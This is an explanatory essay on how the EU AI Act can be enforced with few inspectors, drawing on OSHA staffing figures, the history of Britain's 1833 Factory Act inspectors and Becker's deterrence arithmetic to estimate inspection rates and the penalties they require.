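# Enforcing AI rules with too few inspectors for too many deployers

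## How few inspectors there are for AI rules

Enforcing AI rules means finding out whether the organisations that build, sell and use artificial intelligence comply with the law, and acting when they don't. In the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law of this kind, one office in Brussels and national authorities in 27 member states do this work. The Act binds many thousands of organisations, while the enforcement teams whose size is public have a few dozen people each. Regulators have faced this mismatch before. Britain, for example, began policing its textile mills in 1833 with four inspectors. Most of what regulators know about coping with the problem comes from older fields such as workplace safety and tax.

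### Who has to comply, and what checking means

The AI Act sorts organisations by role. A provider, such as OpenAI, develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as a supermarket chain does when it buys software to sort job applications. If the chain built the software itself, it would be a provider as well.

Suppose the chain receives 30,000 applications a year and uses the software to rank them, so that its recruiters read only the top tenth. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the "high-risk" uses, those that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of the Act will require the chain to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell both workers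 and applicants about it. The chain is already barred, as a rule, from using AI to read its employees' emotions. It must also already support AI literacy, meaning that the staff who handle the software should understand it. The Act originally required deployers to ensure their staff's AI literacy, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduced this in July 2026 to a duty to support it.

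People often use the words "inspection", "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. An inspection is a check by a public authority that has legal power to demand documents or access and to punish violations. An audit is a systematic comparison of an organisation's records and practices with a standard, and can be done by a regulator, a private firm or the organisation's own staff. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For instance, evaluators might give a model several hundred hacking exercises and record how many it completes. At the supermarket chain, an inspector would ask for the logs and interview the person who is supposed to oversee the ranking. An auditor might compare the shares of men and women whom the software passes on to recruiters. Neither would normally test the language model the software runs on, because the chain did not make it and cannot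 change it.

### Who enforces the EU AI Act

That language model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can do many tasks and other firms build products on it. Its provider answers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to answer a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

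According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office oversees some AI systems as well as models. These are systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, covers AI that EU institutions use. National authorities cover the rest, which includes nearly every ordinary deployer. The supermarket chain would deal with the AI Office only if the company that sold it the CV software had also made the underlying model.

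The national body that matters most here is the market surveillance authority, which checks products after they reach the market. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists extensive powers, including remote monitoring, access to providers' documentation, data sets and source code, orders to correct faults, and penalties. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, argues that an AI system's source code may be enormous, may change continuously, and may be too hard for most of these authorities to interpret. That seems right, and the problem extends beyond code, because any right of access is useful only if the authority has staff who can interpret what they obtain.

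The Act's provisions take effect in stages, which Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a Cypriot newspaper's report, sets out with the changes that lawmakers made in 2026:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
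| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; labelling duties for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

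The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes, but lawmakers gave employers and other deployers sixteen more months. The amending regulation cites late technical standards and the "delayed establishment of the governance and the conformity assessment frameworks at national level". In other words, the rules were postponed partly because many of the bodies meant to enforce them did not yet exist. As a result, nobody has yet tried to enforce the high-risk rules against large numbers of deployers, and any view of how that will go has to draw on experience in other fields.

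### The people available

Days before the AI Office gained its powers, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff. This is almost certainly the AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Agence Europe). The New York Times also put the safety unit at about 40 people in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

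The number of enforcers is between 36 and 140. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and Politis put the two units together at 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. The rest of the Office does other work, such as promoting innovation. If the Commission fills every new post, the two units will have roughly 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the nonprofit Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission may not fill its posts quickly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit had no head and that the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty after the application deadline. The Commission has since appointed an adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a panel of 60 independent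 experts now supports both the Office and the national authorities.

Having 71 people to watch the makers of general-purpose models is a different kind of shortage from the one national authorities face. The companies with the most advanced models are few enough for officials to know each by name, but the AI Office may lack the staff to examine any one of them thoroughly. For national authorities, checking one employer's recruitment software might take a competent official only a week or two, but there are thousands of employers.

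Some member states still have no authority, although the deadline for naming one was 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that in March 2026 the Commission's public list showed contact points for only eight of the 27 states, and three of those contact points were provisional. But the list left out some countries that had already acted, including Denmark and Finland. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, made a better count on 17 June 2026 by going through national laws. By its count, nine states had designated both of the authorities that the Act requires (the second kind, a notifying authority, approves the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems). Twelve had made partial progress, often only a draft law, and six had designated nobody.

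Later, larger counts measure different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) catalogued 72 bodies on 1 September, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, across the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It includes Austrian and Belgian bodies, although neither country had formally appointed an authority in June. CMS reaches about 2,000 by counting every product-safety body that might one day encounter AI in its own field, including the Greek recycling agency. All these figures are counts of bodies, not staff. A listed authority may have fifty AI specialists or one official who works on AI one day a week, and the Act requires only that its resources be "adequate".

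American states have mostly left enforcing AI rules to existing prosecutors. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 and California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, all gave enforcement to the state attorney general when they passed, and none set up a separate corps of AI inspectors. The lawyers who would bring AI cases also bring consumer fraud and privacy cases, so a staff figure for AI alone would not mean much.

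### A comparison with workplace safety

The record of workplace safety in the United States suggests that staffing for AI enforcement will not catch up simply because the field gets older. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, is more than fifty years old, yet the country has 1,651 inspectors, 618 federal and 1,033 employed by states, for 12 million workplaces. At that level, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each workplace under its jurisdiction once. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* takes these figures from the 2026 edition of an annual report on deaths at work by the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions.

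The arithmetic behind such a figure is a single division:

years per visit = workplaces ÷ (inspectors × inspections per inspector per year)

The full 12 million cannot go into the formula, because states police many of those workplaces themselves. If half of them, a share assumed purely for illustration, fall to the federal agency, inspecting those six million workplaces over 191 years takes about 31,400 inspections a year. That is about 51 for each of the 618 inspectors, or one a week. This workload is believable, so the union federation's figure of 191 years is at least of the right order of magnitude. The inspection rate, which is the share of regulated firms that the authority inspects in a year, is then 1 ÷ 191, or about half of one percent.

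The Labor Department's inspector general describes the same shortage as the AFL-CIO, which wants more inspectors and so has reason to pick a striking statistic. The inspector general expected about 1,720 federal and state inspectors in 2026, one for every 84,000 workers, according to AIHA's *Office of Inspector General Outlines "Significant Challenges" for OSHA, MSHA* (2026), a summary by an association of workplace health specialists. The number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The time needed to inspect every workplace once rose from 84 years when the AFL-CIO first published its report to 186 years by 2023, according to ASSP's *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the US*. Half a century of political attention to workplace deaths has not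 produced enough inspectors, so there is little reason to expect that concern about CV-sorting software will.

OSHA sends its inspectors mainly where it expects danger or has had a complaint, so the wait at any particular workplace may differ from the 191 years. Inspectors may visit a chemical plant repeatedly and never visit a quiet office.

### An example authority

Real AI authorities publish too little for worked calculations, so this example uses an imaginary national authority. It has 40 inspectors, about as many people as the AI Office has in its safety unit, and each completes 25 inspections a year. An inspector who works about 220 days a year has nearly nine days per inspection to request the documents, visit, go through the logs, write up the findings and deal with the deployer's reply. This is half the pace in the OSHA illustration, which seems fair because a biased ranking is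 harder to see than a missing guard rail. The authority therefore carries out 40 × 25 = 1,000 inspections a year. It is responsible for 50,000 deployers, so its inspection rate is 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2%.

This is nearly four times OSHA's federal rate, but it means one visit every 50 years on average. If the authority picked its 1,000 deployers at random each year, each deployer would have about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of going a decade without a visit. Doubling the staff would raise the annual rate to only 4%. Visiting every deployer annually would take 2,000 inspectors, and no finance ministry is going to pay for that many.

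The weakest number in the example is the 50,000 deployers. Deployers are harder to identify than factories because an organisation becomes one by the way it uses software, which can change in an afternoon. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to polish a job advertisement is doing nothing high-risk, but if the same recruiter pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five, the firm may have become the deployer of a high-risk system without any decision by management. Other firms do not know that a recent update to their personnel software uses AI to rank people. The Act requires public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems, but it puts no such general duty on private deployers, so there is no register from which to count them. Most of the EU's companies are also small, and a firm of twelve people is unlikely to have someone responsible for noticing that it has become a deployer.

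The scope of deployers' legal duties is also unsettled. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. These notifications would give authorities at least a partial list of deployers. But Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission's explanation of which deployers the duty covers was still a draft in November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027.

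OSHA has had this problem with the much simpler question of who must report injuries. Many employers must send the agency a yearly injury summary, and between 2016 and 2020 about 59% of establishments failed to do so, according to AIHA's summary of the inspector general's findings. OSHA could not tell whether certain workplaces met the criteria for reporting, so it could not remind or cite them. The example authority would be in a similar position if it learned that it had 100,000 deployers, not 50,000. Its inspection rate would have been 1% all along, and a random draw could never have selected half of the firms it is supposed to police, because they were not on its list.

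## How Britain enforced the Factory Act of 1833 with four inspectors

Britain spent thirty years failing to enforce its first factory laws, even though textile mills were far easier to find than deployers of AI. Each mill had a waterwheel or a steam engine and a workforce that arrived at dawn. Parliament limited children's working hours in cotton mills in 1802, 1819, 1825 and 1831, but many mill owners ignored the limits because hardly anyone checked. In 1833 Parliament created four paid inspectors to check compliance. They had to report to the government twice a year, and the best of them were frank about how employers cheated them, so their experience is unusually useful to anyone planning a small inspectorate now.

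### Why magistrates and informers failed

The 1802 Act protected apprentices, mostly pauper children whom parishes had sent to the mills. It left enforcement to justices of the peace, unpaid local magistrates who were supposed to appoint two visitors a year for the mills in their county. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) found that some justices inspected mills and tried to correct what they saw, but they were amateurs. One reported that sixteen apprentices shared a bedroom fit for eight, and apparently never measured the room. In some districts nobody had heard of the Act. Meanwhile, mill owners were replacing apprentices with children who lived at home, and the visitors had no authority over these children.

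Robert Owen, a mill owner who had shortened the hours in his own factory, drafted the bill that became the Act of 1819. His draft provided for paid and qualified inspectors. Parliament removed that provision and left enforcement to the justices.

Parliament also tried paying informers half of any fine. A reward of £5 to £10 was a lot of money for a mill worker. But outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the people who worked there could inform, and a worker who did so risked losing his job and finding no other in the district. A spinner who reported illegal hours could also incriminate himself, because spinners hired and paid their own child assistants, called piecers. In seventy Lancashire mills, workers rather than mill owners employed about half of those under eighteen.

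Some reformers wanted harsher punishment. In 1833 Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in Parliament, proposed to double the fine for a second offence, triple it for a third and add a prison term. Richard Oastler, a popular agitator, had recommended flogging and the pillory. Hutchins and Harrison object that no penalty, however just, would have persuaded workers to testify against their own interests. They are surely right, since even a very large fine does not deter an employer whom nobody will accuse.

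In 1833 a royal commission recommended a better system, in which government inspectors would have a right of entry. It did so partly on the advice of mill owners who already kept shorter hours and wanted their competitors to do the same. The owners had asked for officials who lived locally, but the commission preferred travelling inspectors because they would cost less. Travelling inspectors also turned out to owe little to local employers, which was a further advantage.

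### What the Act let the inspectors do

The 1833 Act covered most textile mills that ran on water or steam. It banned the employment of children under nine, except in silk mills. Older children could work at most nine hours a day and 48 hours a week, and they had to attend school. The age limit for these rules rose in stages from eleven to thirteen. Young people above that limit and up to eighteen could work at most twelve hours a day, and not at night.

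In section 17 of the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament blamed the evasion of the earlier law partly on the lack of officers whose special duty was to enforce it. The four new inspectors could enter any mill at any hour when it was running, question anyone they found there, and make witnesses swear an oath. Each inspector could also issue any binding order he thought necessary to carry out the Act, and could impose it on a whole district by publishing it in a local newspaper for two successive weeks.

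Inspectors could also use this rule-making power to order a mill owner to keep a register of the children he employed, with their hours and their absences through sickness, and to send in any other information they asked for. Today this would count as self-reporting, in which a firm discloses its own records, incidents or violations to the regulator. It saved the inspectors a good deal of travelling, but the register's accuracy depended on the honesty of the person who filled it in.

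The hardest fact to establish was a child's age, because England did not register births until 1837. The Act required each young child to appear in person before a surgeon or physician, who certified that the child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. An inspector or magistrate then had to countersign the certificate within three months. Another certificate, stating that the child had passed the upper age limit, allowed an employer to work the child for the full twelve hours. The surgeon was thus an early third-party auditor, a private party other than the regulator or the regulated firm that checks compliance.

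Fines ran from £1 to £20. The inspector or magistrate who tried the case could go below £1, or let the offender off, if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. If a manager or worker had broken the law without the owner's knowledge, the court convicted that person instead of the owner. The Act allowed only one penalty per person per day for each kind of offence so, on its wording, an owner who overworked fifty children in a day faced the same £20 maximum as an owner who overworked one.

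The Act let any inspector hear a complaint, convict the offender and impose a fine, with no appeal except over forged documents. On paper, inspectors therefore did not need the local magistrates to enforce it.

By the usual estimate, Britain had about 3,000 textile mills at this time, or 750 for each inspector. The example authority, with 50,000 deployers and 40 inspectors, has 1,250 deployers for each. The British inspectors started with eight deputies, called superintendents and later sub-inspectors. But the Act let the deputies enter only the schoolroom, the counting-house and other parts of a mill where no manufacturing took place. They could read the register but could not enter the workrooms to check it. Parliament did not correct this until 1844.

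### How Leonard Horner worked

Leonard Horner, the best known of the inspectors, served from 1833 to 1859, first in Scotland and from 1836 in the Lancashire district, the centre of the cotton industry. He had been a linen merchant for 25 years and was a respected geologist. Like all the early inspectors, he owed his post to political friends. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, adds that the inspectors paid their own travelling expenses from their £1,000 salaries and at first often dined or stayed with the mill owners they were inspecting.

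In Lancashire, Horner first made sure that nobody could plead ignorance by writing to every manufacturer and publishing an extract from the regulations in the newspapers, with model registers and time books. He then inspected 596 mills in five weeks, or about twenty a day at six days a week, and started prosecutions against 114 owners, about one for every five mills. Even if his superintendents, who numbered five by the end of the year, did most of the visiting, each man must have covered three or four mills a day, and many of the visits can hardly have gone further than checking the books. But the prosecutions showed owners that the new inspector was serious.

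Once he had made this point, Horner kept prosecution to a minimum, according to Martin's *Leonard Horner* (1969). He decided whether to prosecute by the type of offence and the owner's past conduct. When an offence was trivial or hard to prove, such as a missing certificate or wall notice, he spoke to the owner and extracted a promise to comply. He was readier to prosecute over long hours, but even then only when persuasion was clearly useless or the owner had broken his word. Owners had reason to keep their promises because Horner came back, visiting mills in person as often as he could. He never let his deputies decide whom to prosecute.

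Workers gave him information he could not have got by visiting. He regularly met their representatives, although the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of the inspectorate, advised against it. In 1849 one of his sub-inspectors found nothing wrong at a mill in Earby. That night an anonymous worker sent word, and the sub-inspector discovered under-age children whom the owners had hidden in the latrines.

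Horner also made unusually good use of his duty to report. He wrote about loopholes in the law and magistrates who would not enforce it. The government published the inspectors' reports, newspapers reprinted them, and *The Times* in particular took his side. Home Secretaries often told him to tone his reports down, and in 1856 he refused. He also sent the government draft bills, whether or not it had asked for them. Cawood credits him with drafting the Factory Act of 1844, which turned many of the inspectors' improvised practices into law. This was a very productive use of an inspector's time, because one amended clause could stop an evasion in every mill in the country.

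The staff grew slowly. By Martin's count, the number of sub-inspectors rose from eight in 1833 to 15 in 1845 and 20 in 1864, when the work was mainly in textile mills. It reached 35 in 1868 and 55 in 1878, but by then Parliament had extended the Acts to other factories and to workshops, so there were also more sites to inspect.

Finding honest deputies was hard. One deputy, Daniel Webster, took money from mill owners, and another, Charles Trimmer, seems to have pocketed fines. In 1837 Horner told his deputies in writing never to accept any part of a penalty and to let people know that deputies gained nothing from a prosecution. In 1844 he persuaded the Home Secretary to pay their travelling costs, so they had less reason to depend on the hospitality of the people they inspected.

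### Where enforcement broke down

The age certificates failed first. Cow-doctors and dentists signed them. Many qualified surgeons depended on mill owners and workers for their practice, and even reputable ones were lenient in judging whether a child looked nine. Families also sent an older child to the doctor and then a younger one to the mill with the certificate. One boy in Glasgow went from doctor to doctor and sold the certificates for a shilling or two each.

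Horner's report *Inspectors of Factories*, dated January 1839, describes a girl he met in a mill near Bury. She was eleven, had worked twelve hours a day for more than two years, and had a certificate stating that she was thirteen. Her employer was her father, a spinner on good wages. The surgeon who signed the certificate was respectable and could not explain his signature, and Horner believed that the mill owner knew nothing about it. Nobody had found her on earlier visits, probably because she had stayed away or hidden. News of an inspector travelled ahead of him, which gave mills time to conceal violations.

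The inspectors gradually made the age certificates more reliable. Robert Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, accepted certificates only from surgeons he had named. The Home Secretary thought Rickards had no power to do this but later gave way, and the other inspectors copied him. The appointed surgeons then kept duplicates of their certificates and went round the mills to check them against the children. Horner experimented with height and teeth as measures of age. The 1844 Act gave inspectors a legal right to appoint the surgeons, who were still private practitioners, but mill owners could no longer choose a lenient one.

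The magistrates were a harder problem. The inspectors could try cases themselves, but Horner brought important ones before the local magistrates, many of whom were manufacturers. In 1837 he prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, a reputable firm whose head he knew socially, for many breaches, including employing children without certificates. The owners sat beside the magistrates in the courtroom. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technicalities, convicted on three others, and imposed the minimum penalty of 60 shillings (£3) plus 51 shillings in costs. In 1840 he prosecuted the firm again and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that the offence had taken place but acquitted the firm because it had not been wilful or grossly negligent, and fined the father of the child involved 20 shillings.

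Fines were so low that it often paid to break the law. People around Rochdale called the usual one-pound fine the "sovereign remedy", after the gold coin of that value. The 1844 Act raised the fines, required two magistrates instead of one to hear a case, and barred mill owners and their fathers, sons and brothers from the bench.

Witnesses had good reason to keep quiet. They depended on the accused for their living, and Martin notes that magistrates ignored blatant intimidation. The Act of 1833 had made matters worse by requiring anyone who wanted to bring a complaint to give the accused written notice within fourteen days of the offence, so a worker had to warn his employer before accusing him.

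In 1844 the inspectors also lost their powers to try cases and to make rules. They do not seem to have fought hard to keep the power to try cases. Hutchins and Harrison say that acting as judges had hampered their proper work. A mill owner will not talk openly to a visitor who may sentence him. But after the change, local magistrates decided every case. In 1849 Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. The following year he demanded, without success, that the Home Secretary declare one bench's acquittal illegal.

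James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland from 1836 until his death in 1849, shows how much enforcement depended on the individual inspector. He rarely prosecuted and relied instead on what he called "remonstrances". According to Cawood, he asked Home Secretaries to reduce penalties that his colleagues had won in court, and he scheduled the inspectors' meetings for when Horner was away so that they could reach milder decisions. Contemporaries often suggested that he took bribes or was influenced by his social circle, and Martin calls him lax and possibly corrupt. His critics suspected what is now called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to police. Each inspector ran his own district and answered only to the Home Secretary, and until 1878 the service had no chief inspector who could have corrected him.

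The fiercest dispute was over fencing machinery. The 1844 Act required owners to fence all the shafts that carried power from the engine to the machines. Owners said that a horizontal shaft more than seven feet above the floor could not hurt anyone, and for nine years the inspectors did not insist on fencing those shafts. But shafts close to the ceiling kept catching people who were oiling them or whitewashing the walls. In January 1854, after the Home Secretary told the inspectors that their own neglect was partly to blame, they announced that they would require fencing for every shaft. He then met a deputation of owners and made the inspectors withdraw the announcement. They issued a vaguer one, but accidents did not fall, and in January 1855 they again demanded secure fencing.

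The owners formed an association, charged a subscription of one shilling for each horsepower of machinery, and made Henry Ashworth its president. Horner had prosecuted Ashworth in 1837 and 1840. The association petitioned the government to remove Horner, but the government refused. In 1856 the Court of Queen's Bench upheld the inspectors' literal reading of the fencing law. That same year, the owners' allies in Parliament passed an Act that limited the requirement to places where women, young people or children were likely to come near the shafts.

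### False relays and the fixed working day

Horner remarked in 1840 that employers found it hard to work young people illegally at night because competitors could see the lights in the windows. Overworking small children during the day was easy because nobody outside could tell how long a particular child had been there, and the evasion that gave the inspectors the most trouble exploited this.

By 1848 the law limited women and young people to ten hours' work a day, but those hours could fall anywhere between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Men had no limit. An owner who wanted to run his engine longer needed women and children working beside the men the whole time, so he used what the inspectors called false relays. He kept the same people there all day and staggered their breaks, rather than replacing one group of workers with another as in an honest relay.

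In 1849, the 114 mills in Horner's district that used the system usually started at six in the morning and stopped at half past seven in the evening. Meal breaks took up ninety minutes of this, so the engines ran for twelve hours, two more than a sixteen-year-old could legally work. Suppose the owner of one of these mills sends Mary, who is sixteen, out from 8 to 10 in the morning, John from 10 to 12, and so on through the workforce. An inspector who finds Mary at her machine at 7 p.m. can't tell from that whether she has exceeded her ten hours. The register shows that she rested for two hours. If she worked through them, he can prove it only if he has watched her since 6 a.m. or finds a colleague who will swear to it and risk dismissal. One mill at Stalybridge had 335 women and young people on such timetables. The manager of a large Manchester mill told Horner, "If there were twenty inspectors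 we could defy them all."

Even honest relays did the workers little good. A girl who lived two miles away could not go home for an hour's break in the rain, so she was effectively at the mill for thirteen or fourteen hours. The inspectors believed relays were already illegal, because the 1844 Act counted everyone's hours from when the first protected worker started in the morning. The government's lawyers agreed. But many magistrates would not convict, and in August 1848 the Home Secretary advised the inspectors not to prosecute unless they had reason to think someone had actually worked too long. Horner kept prosecuting, while Stuart let Scottish owners use relays. Lancashire owners who obeyed the law complained they could not compete with those who did not. Horner finally brought a test case, and in 1850 the Court of Exchequer decided against him. The judge strongly suspected that Parliament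 had meant to ban relays, but found that the Act's wording did not.

Parliament then changed the rule so that an inspector could prove a violation from a single observation. The Act of 1850 limited the work of all women and young people to the hours between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, and required them to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. If a mill kept the earlier hours, an inspector who found Mary at her machine at 6.30 p.m. now had enough evidence for a case, regardless of what was written in the register.

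The clearer rule also raised the legal working week from 58 hours to 60, because it allowed ten and a half hours of work in each twelve-hour weekday and fewer on Saturday. Lord Ashley accepted the bargain, and some of his old allies called him a traitor. He was probably right to accept, because a 60-hour limit that is easy to check protects more people than a 58-hour limit that can't be enforced.

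The 1850 Act fixed the working day for women and young people but left out children under thirteen. That year the inspectors found that owners in 257 mills kept 3,742 children on to help the men after the women and young people had gone home. An Act of 1853 extended the fixed day to children.

Cheating continued after that, but the abuse was smaller than under a system that could keep a girl at the mill for up to fifteen hours. Owners began to "nibble", as the inspectors put it, by starting the engine a few minutes early, stopping it a few minutes late and trimming both ends of each meal. When a lookout warned that the inspector was coming, they stopped the engine. The inspectors reckoned that an unscrupulous owner could gain an extra month's work a year this way. The estimate is believable, because it comes to about 50 minutes a day, or eight or nine minutes at each of the six points in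 the day when owners could nibble.

The fixed day raised what is now called the detection rate, the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 deployers the example authority inspects each year are breaking a rule. With the same 40 inspectors, it catches 20 of them at a detection rate of 10% and 180 at a rate of 90%. Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act vary greatly in how easily an inspector can detect a violation. An inspector can establish in a single visit whether a supermarket chain has kept six months of logs from its recruitment software. It is harder to establish whether a competent person really oversaw the software's rankings during those six months, just as it was hard to establish whether Mary had her rest.

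### Did the inspectors make a difference?

Horner thought the law was partly working. In 1840 he told a parliamentary committee that about nine mills in ten probably kept to the twelve-hour limit for young people. He was judging his own work, but he was also quick to report failures. In the same evidence, he said the rules for younger children were much harder to enforce.

Child employment in the mills fell in the years after the Act. By 1838 children under thirteen made up 5.9% of textile workers, according to the official figures that Hutchins and Harrison reproduce. The share rose to 6.1% in 1850 and 6.6% in 1856, after Parliament had lowered the minimum age to eight and introduced half-day work combined with school. These figures need some caution because they rest on recorded ages. The eleven-year-old near Bury would have been counted as thirteen, so some of the recorded fall did not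 happen.

The economic historian Clark Nardinelli has argued that the law was not the main cause of the decline in child labour. In his view, the decline had already begun, as better machinery reduced the need for small assistants and rising incomes allowed families to do without a child's wage. The Factory Acts worked like a tax on employing children and sped the decline up. This is plausible for the long run, but one sign that the Act itself had some force in the 1830s is that wages rose for older children. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1838 that children old enough to work a full day had recently gone from earning 2s. 2d. a week to 4s. 8d., because employers were competing for them. Employers would hardly have paid double for older children if they could have gone on using younger ones without risk.

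Historians have also argued about the inspectors' record in court. The older view, based largely on Horner's complaints, was that biased magistrates made the Acts ineffective. A. E. Peacock challenged this view in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts, 1833–55* (1984), pointing out that the inspectors won most of the cases they brought. Peter Bartrip replied in 1985 that winning cases was not the same as enforcing the law, and Nardinelli, in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985), offered an explanation for the inspectors' high success rate.

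Conviction rates are hard to interpret because inspectors choose their cases. An inspector might find 100 offences, let 80 owners off with a warning, take the 20 strongest cases to court and win 16. His conviction rate would be 80%, but only 16% of the offences he found would have led to a fine, and neither figure would include the offences he never found. Horner chose his cases this way. A high conviction rate is therefore good evidence against the claim that magistrates always protected mill owners, but weak evidence of how many mills obeyed. Horner's one success in seven in 1849 does not settle the matter either, because the courts disagreed that year about the law on relays.

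Scholars also disagree about the inspectors' use of warnings. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in 1979 that so many respectable owners broke the law that the inspectors could not treat them all as criminals. In his account, factory crime became "conventionalized", with prosecution reserved for wilful offenders and ordinary violations accepted as part of running a mill. Bartrip and P. T. Fenn replied in 1980 that the inspectors were using scarce resources sensibly, because there were very few of them, prosecutions were slow and costly, and a warning often achieved as much. Bartrip's *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) begins from the view, common among historians, that central inspection did much to advance Victorian reform.

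Each side has an inspector who fits its case. Horner negotiated over documents, was readier to prosecute over hours, and took owners to court when they broke their promises, which looks like a man rationing his time. Stuart remonstrated and seldom went further, and owners in Scotland could reasonably conclude that the law was optional. An official who merely counted warnings would have found it hard to tell the two men apart. The difference lay in what happened to an owner who ignored one. (The alkali inspectors, who policed chemical works from the 1860s, relied on persuasion even more heavily.)

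In 1977 the economist Howard Marvel suggested that the Act succeeded because it suited powerful employers. Large steam-powered mills could run regular hours all year. Many smaller mills depended on rivers, stood idle in droughts and floods, and made up the lost time with very long days afterwards. A limit on daily hours therefore hurt the water mills more, and Marvel argued that this was why owners of big steam mills were willing to support it.

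A good deal of evidence supports him. In 1831 the larger manufacturers had pressed for stricter proof of night work, to stop smaller neighbours from working longer than they did. The commissioners of 1833 remarked that the demand for inspectors came chiefly from owners who wanted other mills to keep the same hours as theirs. But the *Factories Act 1833* also let water mills work up to three extra hours a week, between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m., to recover lost time, which suggests that the law was not designed to ruin them. Large employers also turned against inspection once it became expensive for them, as the campaign against fencing showed. It seems most likely that a group of large owners helped to get the inspectors appointed for selfish reasons, then found that the inspectors had a right to enter their mills too.

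## How large a penalty must be when inspection is rare

Mill owners around Rochdale could joke about a one-pound fine because breaking the law usually earned them more than that. An employer today can make the same comparison. When an authority visits only 2% of deployers a year, the fine has to be about a hundred times what the employer saves by ignoring the law.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when doing so is worth more to them than the best other use of their time and money. He expressed this as

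value of an offence = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the offender's income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the satisfaction that a given sum brings. For a firm that only counts money, satisfaction and money are the same thing, and the right-hand side shrinks to Y − p × f. The offence pays if Y is larger than p × f. That product is the expected penalty, the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

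For a deployer, Y is the cost of complying, which it saves. The authority has to inspect the firm and then notice the violation, so p is the inspection rate times the detection rate. A violation that comes to light may also cost the firm customers, contracts or the use of its software, and these losses belong beside the penalty. A firm that only counts costs therefore complies when

cost of complying ≤ inspection rate × detection rate × (penalty + other losses)

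Suppose a deployer can save €40,000 a year by not paying anyone competent to oversee its recruitment software. The example authority inspects 2% of deployers a year. If its inspectors notice this violation half the time, the yearly chance of a penalty is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. To offset the saving, the penalty and other losses must then come to €40,000 ÷ 0.01, or €4 million.

A duty that costs money only once is easier to enforce. If the €40,000 paid for a single assessment before the firm started using the software, and inspectors could discover at any time in the next ten years that the firm had skipped it, the chance of a penalty would be 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). A penalty of about €420,000 would then be enough.

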